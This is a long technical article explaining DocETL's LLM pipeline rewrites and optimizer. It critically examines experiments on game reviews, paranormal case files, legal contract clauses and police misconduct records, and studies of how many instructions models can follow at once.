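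Resolving some disagreements requires changing the task. Philippov and colleagues found that merging nearly identical dictionary senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. MedDRA groups its terms under broader headings, so a BioDEX score could give credit for "hepatotoxicity" where the key has "drug-induced liver injury". In 2023, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues similarly proposed using medical dictionaries to accept equivalent terms. But only a person rereading the paper can fix a report that leaves out half the reactions.

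## DocETL: rewriting one instruction into several smaller steps

DocETL generated most of the BioDEX pipeline by rewriting a simpler instruction to compare every paper with every MedDRA term. That rewrite mainly saved money, but Shankar and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Columbia University and the Police Records Access Project built DocETL mostly to improve accuracy through the same kind of rewriting. Their preprint dates from October 2024, and the database journal PVLDB published the paper in 2025.

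Other systems of the time, such as LOTUS and Palimpzest, generally took the user's instruction as given and looked for cheaper ways to run it. Shankar and colleagues assume that the instruction itself is often the problem, because one call that does a complicated job on a long document will miss things however well the user words the prompt. For the journalist's police file, they suggest several replacements for the single map. An extra map could first remove the parts unrelated to misconduct, such as medical reports, or condense every few paragraphs into one. Alternatively, the pipeline could cut the file into chunks, search each chunk and combine the results. Each option raises further choices, such as how many paragraphs to condense at a time. Finding a good combination by hand would take many experiments, which DocETL runs automatically.

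### Thirteen patterns

A user describes a pipeline in a text file that gives each operator's type, prompt and schema. Besides map, filter and reduce, DocETL's rewrites use several other operators. Split cuts a text into chunks, gather adds surrounding text to each chunk, and unnest turns a list into separate records, so a file with five officers becomes five records with one officer each. All three run as ordinary code, without a model. Parallel map runs several prompts on the same document. Resolve merges different names for the same thing, and equijoin matches records from two collections by asking a model whether they belong together.

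A rewrite directive is an abstract pattern for replacing one operator with several. Shankar and colleagues avoid the word "rule" because a database rule fully determines the result, while a directive leaves a model to write the new prompts and schemas, and it can write them in endless ways. The table lists all 13 directives. An arrow means "then", and a plus sign joins steps that run independently.

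| Family | Original | Replacement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | map | split → gather → map → reduce | Handle a long document in chunks |
| | split | map → split | Extract facts that every chunk needs, such as a contract's date |
| | split → gather | split → (map + map) → gather | Write summaries and collect headings to add to the chunks |
| | gather | gather → filter | Drop irrelevant chunks, such as a reference list |
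| | gather → map | gather → map → unnest | Flatten the lists that come from the chunks |
| | reduce | finer reduce → reduce | Summarize by city, then by state |
| Splitting the task | map | map → map → … | Do dependent steps in order |
| | map | (map + map + …) → reduce | Do unrelated steps separately |
| | reduce | map → reduce | Pull out the relevant part of each document before combining |
| | equijoin | (map + map) → equijoin | Shorten both sides before matching them |
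| Fixing model habits | map | map → (check → revise) | Gleaning, a second pass over the output |
| | reduce | reduce → (check → revise) | Gleaning for combined output |
| | reduce | resolve → reduce | Merge names before grouping by them |

### Gather, and a chunk full of pronouns

If DocETL splits a 160,000-token police file into 1,000-token chunks, some of the 160 chunks make no sense on their own. Suppose chunk 41 comes from an interview transcript and contains the sentence "He hit him twice after the cuffs were on." Both names are a page earlier, in chunk 40. A model that receives only chunk 41 can leave the officer's name blank, or it can take another name from the chunk and attribute the act to the wrong person.

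Gather prevents this by building a longer text around chunk 41. DocETL's *Gather Operation* describes a format in which the text can open with the headings that chunk 41 falls under, followed by summaries of the early chunks and the full text of chunk 40. Chunk 41 follows, between marks that show where it begins and ends. Each piece has its number, and a note gives the number of characters skipped at each gap. The model can now identify "he". The marks also let the prompt limit the task to incidents in the main chunk. Without them, the model would probably list an incident in chunk 40 twice, once in the call for chunk 40 and again in the call for chunk 41, where chunk 40 is included as context.

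The headings help in a similar way. In a 74-page contract, chunk 20 starts under a third-level heading, "ctDNA Licenses". Gather adds the top-level heading "Grant of License" from chunk 18 and the second-level heading from chunk 19 to show where the chunk belongs in the contract.

Adding context raises the cost because the model processes it on every call. With one previous chunk included in full, the 160 calls total about 319,000 input tokens, twice the length of the file. One of the settings that DocETL tries for very small chunks adds five chunks before and two after, which would bring the total to about 1.26 million tokens. Summaries are much cheaper than full chunks. DocETL's documentation advises adding later text only where it is essential, such as when a table continues onto the next page.

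Gather mostly adds context from earlier in the document, so it does little for the internal affairs file, where a finding on page 300 overturns an allegation on page 12. The call that reads page 12 will list the allegation without the finding. The call that reads page 300 may record the reversal, but only if the map's schema has a field for findings. The final reduce can then connect the two.

A rule near the start of a document, like the restatement note in ExtractBench Pro's holdings report, is easier to pass to later chunks. The directive that puts a map before the split uses that map to extract information from the document, then attaches it to every chunk. In the documentation's example, the information is a merger agreement's date, parties and value. The weakness is that a model has to predict what every chunk will need. Dates and parties are obvious choices, but a note about amendments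 probably isn't.

### Chained and isolated steps

Chaining replaces one map operation with several, each working on the output of the previous one. For example, a prompt that asks for a summary of all misconduct might be split into one that lists incidents of given types, such as excessive force, and another that summarizes each listed incident. Both prompts are simpler than the original, but the second step can't recover incidents that the first step misses. If the listing step finds 80% of the incidents and the summary step keeps 95% of those, the final output covers 76%.

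Isolating suits tasks whose parts don't depend on each other. For customer feedback, one prompt could classify the sentiment, another identify the product features mentioned, and another flag urgent complaints, and a reduce step could then join the answers. An error in one answer can't affect the others, but each call includes the whole document, so five isolated prompts use about five times as much input as one. The optimizer chose this pattern over chunking in the contract experiment.

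The remaining two directives in this family shorten documents before a harder step. To summarize complaints about shipping for each product category, a map could first shorten every long review to a sentence or two on shipping, and the reduce would then read only those. Databases similarly discard irrelevant records as early as possible, but Shankar and colleagues didn't add a general directive for that. They found that models judging relevance relied too heavily on the prompt's wording and kept too much. A model-run filter also needs a call for every document, so it costs as much as a map.

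### Gleaning

Gleaning gives the model a second chance at its own output. The process runs as follows.

1. The map runs as usual, and the model returns an answer.
2. A checking step receives the original prompt, the document and the answer, along with a validation prompt written for the task, such as "Does this list include every officer who appears in the transcript?"
3. If the checker finds a problem, it describes what to fix. Otherwise the process ends.
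4. The original model receives the whole exchange, including the feedback, and writes a new answer.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the checker has no more complaints or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

In the paper's illustration, a model extracts Officer X from a transcript but misses Officer Y. The checker points out the omission, and the second answer includes both. Gleaning should help because it forces a check whether or not the model would have made one, and Rodionov and colleagues found that padding made reasoning models stop sooner and check less. But the checker reads the same long document and may overlook the same witness statement on page 212. It may also report omissions that don't exist, which could raise recall but lower precision.

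Gleaning at least doubles the number of model calls, according to DocETL's *Operators*. Users can choose a cheaper model for the checking, or skip the check when the first answer passes a simple test, such as a minimum length.

### Merging names

A reduce that groups records by officer needs each officer to appear under one name. Resolve uses a comparison prompt to check whether two entries refer to the same person, and a resolution prompt to pick one name for all matching entries. The comparison can include the records as well as the names, because two officers may both appear as "J. Smith". If the model merges them by mistake, one officer's summary will contain the other's misconduct, which for a journalist is worse than having one officer's records split between two incomplete summaries.

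The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of names. A thousand names make 499,500 pairs, so DocETL discards most pairs before asking a model about them. It converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares only pairs above a similarity threshold. To set the threshold, DocETL takes a few hundred pairs that already look similar, has a model decide which are duplicates, and picks the value that keeps 95% of those duplicates. The 95% applies only to the sampled pairs and relies on the model's own judgment of which are duplicates. A nickname that has little in common with the official name may never enter the sample.

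### How the optimizer chooses

DocETL's rewrites can change the answer to a query. In an ordinary database they can't, because two methods of joining tables return identical rows and the optimizer only has to pick the faster one. In DocETL, a new prompt may define misconduct more narrowly than the user did, and a shortening step may cut something that a later step needs. In the police study, one rewritten pipeline lost the dates and places from most of its summaries. DocETL therefore has to run each candidate and examine the output. It uses a generation agent, a model that fills in the directives, and a validation agent, a model that judges the results without an answer key from the user.

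The optimizer works through the pipeline from the first operator to the last:

1. It takes the next operator, together with any already optimized operators just before it that form a pattern some directive can replace.
2. It runs this part of the pipeline on a sample of documents.
3. The validation agent writes a checking prompt for this particular task and applies it to the sample output. If the output is good enough, the optimizer keeps the step and moves on.
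4. If not, the generation agent applies every directive that fits, writing the new prompts and schemas. Each new operator goes through the same procedure from step 1 before the optimizer continues.
5. The optimizer runs every resulting plan on the sample. The validation agent rates each output, and the optimizer averages the ratings for each plan.
6. The validation agent compares the six best plans in pairs, and the plan with the most wins replaces the original step.

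The pairwise comparisons are more reliable than the ratings, but they multiply quickly. A hundred plans, which is a realistic number, make 4,950 pairs, while six make 15. (The ratings run from 1 to 4 in the preprint's pseudocode and from 1 to 5 in its text.)

The recursion in step 4 can produce complex pipelines. The split directive turns a map into four operators, including a new map over chunks. If the new map's output is still poor, the optimizer may break that map into separate prompts and add gleaning to each.

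A model can't reliably guess some settings, such as the best chunk size, so DocETL's optimizer tries a range of sizes, from 15% of the average document's length up to the full length. It combines each size with several gather settings, which run from no context to a summary of everything before the chunk.

The optimizer is more likely to sample longer documents, and it starts with a larger sample if earlier steps discard most documents. For example, if one step keeps half of the documents and the next keeps 30% of those, the optimizer starts with 6.67 times as many so that the following step has enough to work on. The chosen plan may still fail on the full collection if every sampled document fits in the context window but some of the others don't.

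The more serious weakness is that a model writes the plans, writes the tests and grades the results. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may share biases, though users can assign different models to write and judge the plans. They cite evidence that models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them. In their own trial of 30 generated plans for the contract task, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the true F1 scores, even though a fifth of the plans had prompts that left out the contract.

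DocETL's *Optimization* now lists this optimizer as deprecated and recommends MOAR instead. Wei and colleagues criticize the original for ignoring cost and for settling early steps before considering later ones. With MOAR, the user has to define what counts as a good result by writing a function that scores the output. That function may call a model judge.

### Game reviews: fewer invented IDs

Every pipeline in the DocETL paper ran on gpt-4o-mini, and the DocETL runs date from September 2024, so the scores are out of date. The model's context window held 128,000 tokens, and the documents that exceeded it would fit easily in a window of a million. The experiments are still useful for seeing what the directives do and how large a gain each test can support.

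In one of them, Shankar and colleagues made one document for each of ten popular games on Steam, an online game store. Each document contained 300 customer reviews in no particular order, and each review had an ID and a date but not the customer's rating. The pipeline had to pick ten positive and ten negative reviews, spread evenly over time, and list them from oldest to newest.

The researchers measured the hallucination rate as the share of returned review IDs that are not in the document. For the reviews that do exist, they checked whether the pipeline's label, positive or negative, matched the customer's rating. To score the order, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of reviews in a list. If no two have the same date,

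tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfectly ordered list scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a random one averages 0.

The baseline was a single map, with text cut from the middle of each document that was too long until it fitted. The optimizer's plan split each document into chunks of 104,652 tokens without gathered context. It then ran separate maps for positive and negative reviews on each chunk, with one round of gleaning each, and combined the results with a reduce. For comparison, a simple program without a language model extracted reviews and classified them with a standard sentiment tool.

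| Measure | Single map, text cut to fit | Optimized pipeline | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented review IDs | 46.5% | 31.2% | – |
| Correct sentiment | 66.4% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.470 | 0.631 | – |
| Cost | $0.12 | $1.48 | – |
| Time | 29 seconds | 174 seconds | 16 seconds |

In a list of 20 reviews, about six would have invented IDs instead of nine. The rise in tau means about 82% of pairs were in the right order, up from 74%. Optimizing the pipeline added a one-time cost of $6.60.

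The baseline did not receive all the reviews. Shankar and colleagues estimate that a single map over the full text would have cost $0.28 instead of $0.12, so it probably received less than half of them. This makes the comparison unequal, but the missing text doesn't obviously explain the invented IDs. The reviews were in no particular order, so the cut left something like a random sample, with plenty of real reviews to pick 20 from, and the shorter input should, if anything, have made the task easier.

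The optimized pipeline read all the text, requested positive and negative reviews separately, and checked its work, but no run tested these changes one at a time, so it is unclear which of them helped. Shorter input is an unlikely cause, because the chunks were still more than 100,000 tokens long. Gleaning probably improved the order, since the checker flagged reviews as not sorted by date in nearly every case. The test is also small, with about 200 review IDs from ten documents. If invented IDs cluster in a few games, as errors did in ExtractBench Pro, the 15-point improvement is less certain than the number of IDs suggests.

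Ordinary code could do better on both measures. One line can sort the reviews by date, and another can check that each returned ID is in the document. Without that check, a list in which almost a third of the IDs are not in the document is still unusable. DocETL already let users attach Python checks to an operator, with a retry when a check failed, but none of the 13 directives replaces model work with code. Shankar and colleagues have since made that replacement one of DocETL's standard optimizations.

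### Paranormal case files: more places found

The documents in the other experiment were short, and the difficulty was instead in combining them. Shankar and colleagues collected 733 case files, averaging 700 words each, on reported paranormal events from The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified government documents. The task was to list all the distinct places where people had reported each type of event.

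The baseline used a map step to name the type of event in each file and a reduce step to list the places for each type. The map step labeled events inconsistently, so "UFO Sighting", "Category: UFO Sighting" and "Event Type: UFO Sighting" became separate groups, and most types ended up with a single file. Shankar and colleagues report 233 types in the text and 164 in the results table, in both the preprint and the published paper. The optimizer added a resolve step that merged the labels into 83 types, a reduction of about half or nearly two-thirds, depending on which starting count is correct.

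The optimizer also changed the reduce step. With merged labels but the original reduce step, one call read all the files of a type, and the pipeline found 298 places. The new reduce step worked in batches of 41 files, a method called folding. The first call reads one batch and writes a list of places. Each later call receives the list so far, the model's own working notes and the next batch, and extends the list. With folding, the pipeline found 435 places, or 46% more. It cost $1.34 instead of $1.16, plus $0.50 for the optimization, and took twice as long.

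Both pipelines used merged types, so the gain from 298 to 435 comes from folding alone. Shankar and colleagues report no count of places for the unmerged baseline, because its groups were too fragmented to mean much.

They attribute the gain to the model losing details when it reads too many files at once, but the cause may be simpler. DocETL cuts text from the middle of any input that is too long, and 128,000 tokens hold only about 137 files of this length. If one type had more files than that, which is plausible for UFO sightings on this website, the original reduce never received all of them, and folding would have helped by letting the model read the missing files.

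The paper labels the 298 and the 435 "recall", but they are counts. Calculating recall requires knowing how many places a perfect list would contain, and nobody made such a list. A count can rise because a system finds more places or because it is less strict about what it accepts. For example, the non-model baseline, a program that picks out place names with a standard language-processing library, also scored 435, although about a third of its answers were wrong.

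The evaluation therefore relies heavily on precision, which is reportedly 100% for DocETL. Shankar and colleagues used a program to check whether each place appeared in the source text and could be found on a map, and they checked difficult cases such as rivers and mountain ranges by hand. By that test, a witness's home town would count as correct even if the sighting happened elsewhere. The published table also lists a hallucination rate of 1% for the same pipeline. The two figures can't both be exact, because the paper defines a hallucination as a place that is not in the source text, and such a place would lower precision.

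Nobody scored how well the resolve step merged types. If it had put ghosts and humanoid sightings under one type, the count of places would barely have changed. The experiment also leaves out an obvious alternative from DocETL's own directives, extracting the places from each file first and then combining the short lists. Each extraction call would then have read at most one case file, and code could have removed most of the duplicates.

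## Finding 41 kinds of clause in legal contracts

A single model call can also fail on a short document because the prompt asks for too many things. Shankar and colleagues tested DocETL on finding 41 kinds of clause in commercial contracts. These contracts average 7,727 words, or about 10,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of gpt-4o-mini's context window.

### Labels made for the task

The contracts come from the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (*CUAD*), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) built with the Atticus Project, a nonprofit group of legal experts. It has 510 contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator, some a few pages long and others more than a hundred. Law students labeled 13,101 passages, each with one of 41 types of clause that lawyers look for when they review a contract. Some types are basic facts, such as the parties, the dates and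 the governing law. Others limit what a company can do or expose it to costs. An anti-assignment clause, for example, requires consent or notice before a party transfers the contract to someone else.

Students made these labels specifically for this task, whereas the safety reports behind BioDEX had another purpose. Each student trained for 70 to 100 hours and followed more than 100 pages of rules, and three other annotators verified every label. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the work was worth more than $2 million, assuming $500 an hour. On average, the passages of any one type make up about 0.25% of a contract, or roughly 20 words.

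### When a quotation counts as a match

The system returns a list of clause types, each with a quotation from the contract. Shankar and colleagues count an entry as correct if the type is right and the quotation overlaps enough with the expert's passage. They measure overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

J = (words in both passages) / (words in either passage)

An entry passes if J is above 0.15. Suppose the expert marked a clause of 40 different words. Quoting 12 of them scores 12/40 = 0.30 and passes, while quoting only five scores 5/40 = 0.125 and fails. A passage of 250 different words that contains the whole clause scores 40/250 = 0.16 and narrowly passes.

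This rule is much looser than the original. Hendrycks and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5, so a quotation from inside the 40-word clause would need 20 words. Shankar and colleagues chose a low threshold because their prompts contain no examples, so the model has to guess how much to quote. They tried other thresholds and found similar differences between systems. A pass under their rule means the system found the right place in the contract, but the 12 quoted words could easily leave out an exception that changes what the clause means.

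### One call and 21 calls

The baseline was a single map over each contract, with a one-sentence description of each of the 41 types in the prompt. DocETL's optimizer replaced it with 21 separate maps, each looking for one to three related types, such as the agreement date and the effective date, and a reduce that joined the results. This change applies the directive that isolates independent subtasks. Shankar and colleagues ran the systems on the first 50 contracts, using gpt-4o-mini as the only model.

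| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Characters per quotation | Clause types not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocETL, 21 maps | 0.401 | 0.719 | 0.477 | 163 | 0% |
| DocETL, one map | 0.341 | 0.430 | 0.379 | 49 | 7.2% |
| LOTUS, one map | 0.402 | 0.471 | 0.393 | 46 | 7.3% |
| Aryn, one query | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.352 | 50 | 6.9% |
| Palimpzest | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 35 | 0% |
| Program without a language model | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.190 | 213 | 0% |

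Each F1 is an average over contracts, so it can't be calculated exactly from the precision and recall beside it. The smallest gain the DocETL paper reports, 21%, is the rise from LOTUS's 0.393 to DocETL's 0.477.

Splitting the prompt from one DocETL map into 21 raised recall, the share of labeled clauses found, from 43% to 72%, but raised precision by only six points. Processing the 50 contracts cost $1.46 instead of $0.08, which is 18 times as much but still only about three cents a contract. The optimization cost another $1.58.

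The DocETL, LOTUS and Aryn baselines sent nearly the same request to the same model, so the differences between their scores show how much small changes in wording matter. Their recall ranged from 0.370 to 0.471. The 21 maps had far higher recall than all three baselines, but their precision was level with that of LOTUS and below that of Aryn.

Labeled clauses make up about 10% of a contract, so a complete answer would be under a thousand words plus the field names, and limited output length probably doesn't explain the single map's low recall. Part of the 21 maps' gain may come from the scoring rule. The single map's quotations average 49 characters, or about eight words, and eight words from inside a clause pass only if the clause has no more than 53 different words. The 21 maps quoted about 27 words on average, enough to pass for clauses of up to 180 words. The single map may have found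 some clauses but failed because it quoted too little of them. The longer average could also mean that the 21 maps found more of the long clauses. Re-scoring by the position of each quotation instead of its length would separate the two effects.

Shankar and colleagues define hallucination unusually narrowly in this test, as the share of entries whose clause type is not one of the 41. An invented sentence labeled "Governing Law" would lower precision but would not count as a hallucination. The optimized pipeline's rate of 0% therefore shows only that it kept to the list, which is easier when each prompt names only one to three types. A short program could check whether the quotations came from the contract by searching for each one in the text.

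Older models did surprisingly well on the same task. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues trained several models on CUAD's labels, with a separate question for each clause type. The best, a Microsoft model called DeBERTa, had a precision of 44.0% when they set it to find 80% of the clauses, even under the stricter 0.5 rule. This isn't an exact comparison with the 21 maps, because the contracts and the averaging differ. As with FLAN-T5 on the drug reactions, training on the key's labels probably taught the model what the annotators wanted, including how much to quote.

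### Thirty plans written by a model

The optimizer's plan was one of many possible rewrites. To find out how good such plans usually are, Shankar and colleagues had a GPT-4o agent write 30 of them for the contract task. Ten used chaining, ten used isolating and ten used gleaning. The researchers ran all 30 on the same 50 contracts.

Six plans, all chained, never inserted the contract into the prompt. DocETL replaces a placeholder in each prompt with the document's text, but the agent had left out the placeholder and written something like "extract the clause from the document". A program that checks for the placeholder would catch this error before the first model call.

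Of the 30 plans, 20 had better recall than the single map and 14 had better precision, but only 12 had a better F1. Excluding the six broken plans, half still had no better F1 than the single map. Isolated steps consistently beat chained ones, probably because finding one type of clause rarely depends on finding another. Three plans had a higher F1 than the plan DocETL's optimizer picked in the main experiment, but none had higher recall.

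Because the plans vary so much, the result depends heavily on choosing the right one. The optimizer's judge, gpt-4o-mini, ranked the 30 plans without seeing the answer key. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.642 with the ranking by true F1, so it put about 82% of pairs in the right order. Some of those pairs were easy, because six of the plans were broken. If the judge ranked those six last, that accounts for 144 of the 435 pairs, and its tau on the other 24 plans would be only about 0.49, with about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. A ranking this accurate is enough to avoid the worst plans but not to reliably find the best one.

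### How many instructions one prompt can hold

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with the number of instructions alone. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, exactly as given. The lists had between 10 and 500 words, and a program checked which ones appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, while GPT-4o's accuracy dropped with shorter lists. As the lists grew, most errors became omissions instead of near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability".

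Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, ran a stricter test on GPT-4o mini, the model from the contract experiment. Each instruction tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no instruction depends on any other and each replacement is either right or wrong. Over 2,958 requests, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. When the text consisted entirely of words to replace, that fell to 18 or 19. The 41 clause types are slightly above the higher figure, but the model's limit for clause types is probably much lower, because it has to read a description of each type, judge whether each passage fits it and copy the right part.

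Newer models can follow far more instructions at once. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun of the business-report test by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Three of the original models scored within about ten points of their 2025 results. Newer models included every word on a 500-word list, so Arize made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at almost every length up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and omitted nearly half at 2,000. Including a word is among the easiest instructions, and Arize cautions that the result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction.

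Scores are lower when the rules are harder. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a set closing sentence and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules.

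These results are less contradictory than they seem, because Arize counted the share of instructions followed and Eliav counted the share of answers without a single violation. If a model follows each of 40 rules 96.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will follow all of them in

0.965^40 ≈ 24%

of its answers. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures are in fact close to independent. She gave 14 models between one and 12 constraints on a text and found that none followed them all reliably beyond five or six, mainly because small failure rates multiply.

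Splitting a prompt into several calls helps only when each extra request makes the model worse at the others. Otherwise, 21 calls would make as many mistakes as one. Eliav's results suggest that this happens too. At 96.5% per rule, about nine of Sonnet 5's 160 essays with 80 rules should have been perfect, and none were. But all the rules apply to the same essay, so they can also interfere with each other, while clause types don't. The contract test counts every clause separately, so multiplying success rates across clauses can't explain the single map's recall of 0.430. GPT-4o mini was worse at finding a given clause when it also had to look for 40 other kinds.

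### A better model in a single call

If crowded prompts mainly hurt weak models, a better model should need less splitting. Wei and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They tested MOAR, DocETL's newer optimizer, on CUAD with the same 0.15 rule. Each system could tune on 40 contracts, though the original DocETL optimizer had no access to their labels, and then ran on 100 others. MOAR scored an F1 of 0.762, Palimpzest 0.694, the original DocETL optimizer 0.471 and LOTUS 0.402. MOAR and Palimpzest could choose among 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, while the original DocETL optimizer had only gpt-4o-mini.

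Wei and colleagues also ran the original prompt, with all 41 clause types in one call, on every model in the pool. The best result was within five points of MOAR's, so it must have been at least 0.71. One call to a better model did far better than 21 calls to gpt-4o-mini had done in the earlier test. MOAR's main advantage over that single call was that it reached the same accuracy for less than half the cost.

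In one of the best MOAR pipelines, a program first searched the contract for patterns typical of the clauses and extracted a fixed amount of text around each match, so the model read only those pieces. This step cut the cost by 49% and raised accuracy by 3%. Accepting about 2% lower accuracy cut the cost by 91%.

The 0.762 score also seems fairly stable. When Wei and colleagues replaced GPT-5, which produced the rewrites, with either of two open models, the best pipelines scored 0.763 and 0.764. MOAR's pipelines did about as well on the 100 new contracts as on the 40 used for tuning.

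### Who sets up the baseline

Palimpzest scored 0.022 in the 2024 test and 0.694 in Wei and colleagues' test. Its 2024 score was far below that of the program without a language model, which strongly suggests a set-up problem. Palimpzest generates its own prompts from a description of the output fields, and Shankar and colleagues put the clause descriptions there. Palimpzest's optimizer then selected code instead of a language model to extract the clauses. Shankar and colleagues reported this and suggested that they might have had trouble configuring the system.

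*Abacus*, by Palimpzest's developers, reports a third test. They limited every system to gpt-4o-mini and ran each one ten times on different sets of 100 contracts. The table shows the F1 scores from all three tests.

| System | Shankar and colleagues | *Abacus* | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocETL, original optimizer | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| LOTUS | 0.393 | 0.234 | 0.402 |
| Palimpzest | 0.022 | 0.662 | 0.694 |
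| MOAR | – | – | 0.762 |

Palimpzest trails DocETL by 0.455 in the first column and leads it by about 0.2 in the others. Better models can't explain this reversal, because Palimpzest scored 0.662 with gpt-4o-mini alone. Some of the change is real progress from the Abacus optimizer, which did not exist in 2024. Abacus had several model calls each draft a full list of clauses and another call merge the drafts. The rest of the change comes from the set-up, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

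LOTUS gives a cleaner estimate of how much a team's set-up affects the score, because it does not optimize a map and all three teams were therefore testing essentially one gpt-4o-mini call per contract. The DocETL team's versions scored 0.393 and 0.402, while the Palimpzest team's scored 0.234, with a standard deviation of 0.005 over the ten runs. The choice of contracts can't explain a gap of 0.16. The remaining explanations are the wording of the prompt, the handling of badly formatted answers and perhaps details of the scoring. On this task, then, a rival team's set-up can lower a system's score by about 0.16, more than the 0.084 by which DocETL beat LOTUS in the first test.

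DocETL's scores are similar across the three columns but varied more within the *Abacus* test, where the standard deviation was 0.106. The optimizer produced a different pipeline in each run, with two to seven steps. The best three-step pipeline scored 0.637, while the worst seven-step pipeline scored 0.353, below the single map in the original test. Splitting a task into more steps evidently does not guarantee better results, and a user who runs this optimizer once could get either kind of pipeline.

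MOAR's lead of 0.068 over Palimpzest is more credible than the earlier gaps. Wei and colleagues used a pipeline that Palimpzest's developers had supplied and doubled the number of samples Palimpzest could use for tuning. Optimization costs were also similar, at $44.00 for MOAR and $54.90 for Palimpzest. The lead is well above the standard deviation of 0.010 that *Abacus* found for Palimpzest between sets of contracts. Still, only MOAR's developers ran this comparison.

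F1 also doesn't distinguish missed clauses from false alarms, a difference that matters to a lawyer. In the *Abacus* test, Palimpzest's precision was 87.2% and its recall 53.0%, so most of what it returned was right but it missed nearly half of the clauses. In the first test, DocETL's 21 maps found 72% of the clauses, at a precision of 40%. A lawyer who has to be sure that a contract contains no exclusivity clause may prefer DocETL despite its lower F1, and discard the false alarms by hand.

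## Police misconduct records: grading output without an answer key

The contract labels let three teams score their systems against the same answers. Shankar and colleagues had no labels for DocETL's first example task, which is to summarize each officer's misconduct from California police records. They took 227 documents from the Police Records Access Project's collection. The documents averaged 12,500 tokens, or about 30 pages, and 2% exceeded gpt-4o-mini's limit of 128,000 tokens. Those four or five files must have held about a fifth of the text. The documents mention several hundred officers, and nobody knew how many separate cases they covered. They also contain personal information, so the researchers could not publish them and no other team can repeat the test.

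### One summary per officer

In the baseline pipeline, a map step lists the officers who committed misconduct in each document, and an unnest step gives each officer a separate record. A resolve step then merges different versions of the same name, and a reduce step uses the relevant documents to write one summary per officer. Engineers and journalists on the project wrote the prompts, including the definition of misconduct. The pipeline cut text from the middle of documents that were too long.

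DocETL had added the resolve step itself, because the output was "very incorrect" without it. The comparison therefore shows only what further rewriting adds. (For its real work, the project uses a purpose-built program to group the names, and people then check the groups.)

The optimizer considered more than 200 variants. In a simple one, the map also writes a short summary of each officer's misconduct in the document, and the final reduce reads only those summaries. Another variant extracts the types of misconduct as well. The plan that the optimizer chose has more steps:

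1. A map extracts facts about the whole document.
2. A split cuts the document into chunks of 12,840 tokens.
3. Two maps summarize the chunks and collect their headings. A gather step then gives each chunk its headings, the two previous chunks in full and summaries of everything earlier.
4. A map extracts the officers and their misconduct from each chunk, with one round of gleaning to check and revise the result.
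5. A reduce combines the results for each document.
6. The pipeline merges the names and writes one summary per officer.

Because a chunk is slightly longer than the average document, most documents probably stayed whole, and the splitting affected only the long ones.

Shankar and colleagues wrote three yes-or-no criteria for grading the summaries. Each summary must give a specific name for the officer ("Officer 1" fails), include a date and a location, and describe each identified instance of misconduct extensively. The table gives the share of summaries that passed and the cost of running each pipeline.

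| | Baseline | With summaries | With summaries and types | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific name | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Date and location | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Extensive description | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Cost | $2.24 | $0.55 | $0.55 | $1.35 |

Shankar and colleagues describe the chosen plan as 1.34 times as accurate as the baseline, the ratio of their average scores (0.86 and 0.64). But the plan with summaries and types averages 0.85 at less than half the cost. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from summarizing each document before combining them, and the chunks, added context and second pass contributed about 0.01. They may have helped more on the longest files, which the researchers did not score separately.

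The plan with summaries alone left out the date or location 90% of the time. Its final step could use only the summaries from the map step, which evidently lacked those details. Extracting the types of misconduct shouldn't by itself restore the dates, so the model probably also changed the prompt when it wrote that variant. The ranking depends on the choice of criteria. Without the criterion on dates and locations, the plan with summaries alone would have come first, averaging 0.86 against 0.84 for the chosen plan.

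The optimization took about 20 minutes and cost roughly $100, mostly because the validation agents had to read long documents. That is a lot for a pipeline that costs $1.35 to run, but the project had already spent more than $50,000 processing its full collection. The optimized pipeline saves $0.89 per 227 documents compared with the baseline, so the optimization would pay for itself after about 25,500 documents.

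### Officers who never appear

All three criteria apply only to the summaries a pipeline produces. Suppose ten officers in the files committed misconduct. A pipeline that returns all ten, with seven good summaries, scores 0.70, while one that returns only the four most obvious officers, all with good summaries, scores 1.00. The third criterion covers only the instances the pipeline identified, so a missed incident doesn't lower the score either. Shankar and colleagues don't report how many officers each pipeline returned. Those counts might at least have revealed a large difference between pipelines.

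The criteria also don't test whether the content is true. A summary that blames the officer who reported a baton strike passes all three if it gives the date, the place and a full description. *Police Records Access Project*, by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, describes a wrong or misleading date in the public database that the project later released. One record is dated October 31, 2023, but the underlying document gives an incident date of September 2014. A summary with the 2023 date would also pass.

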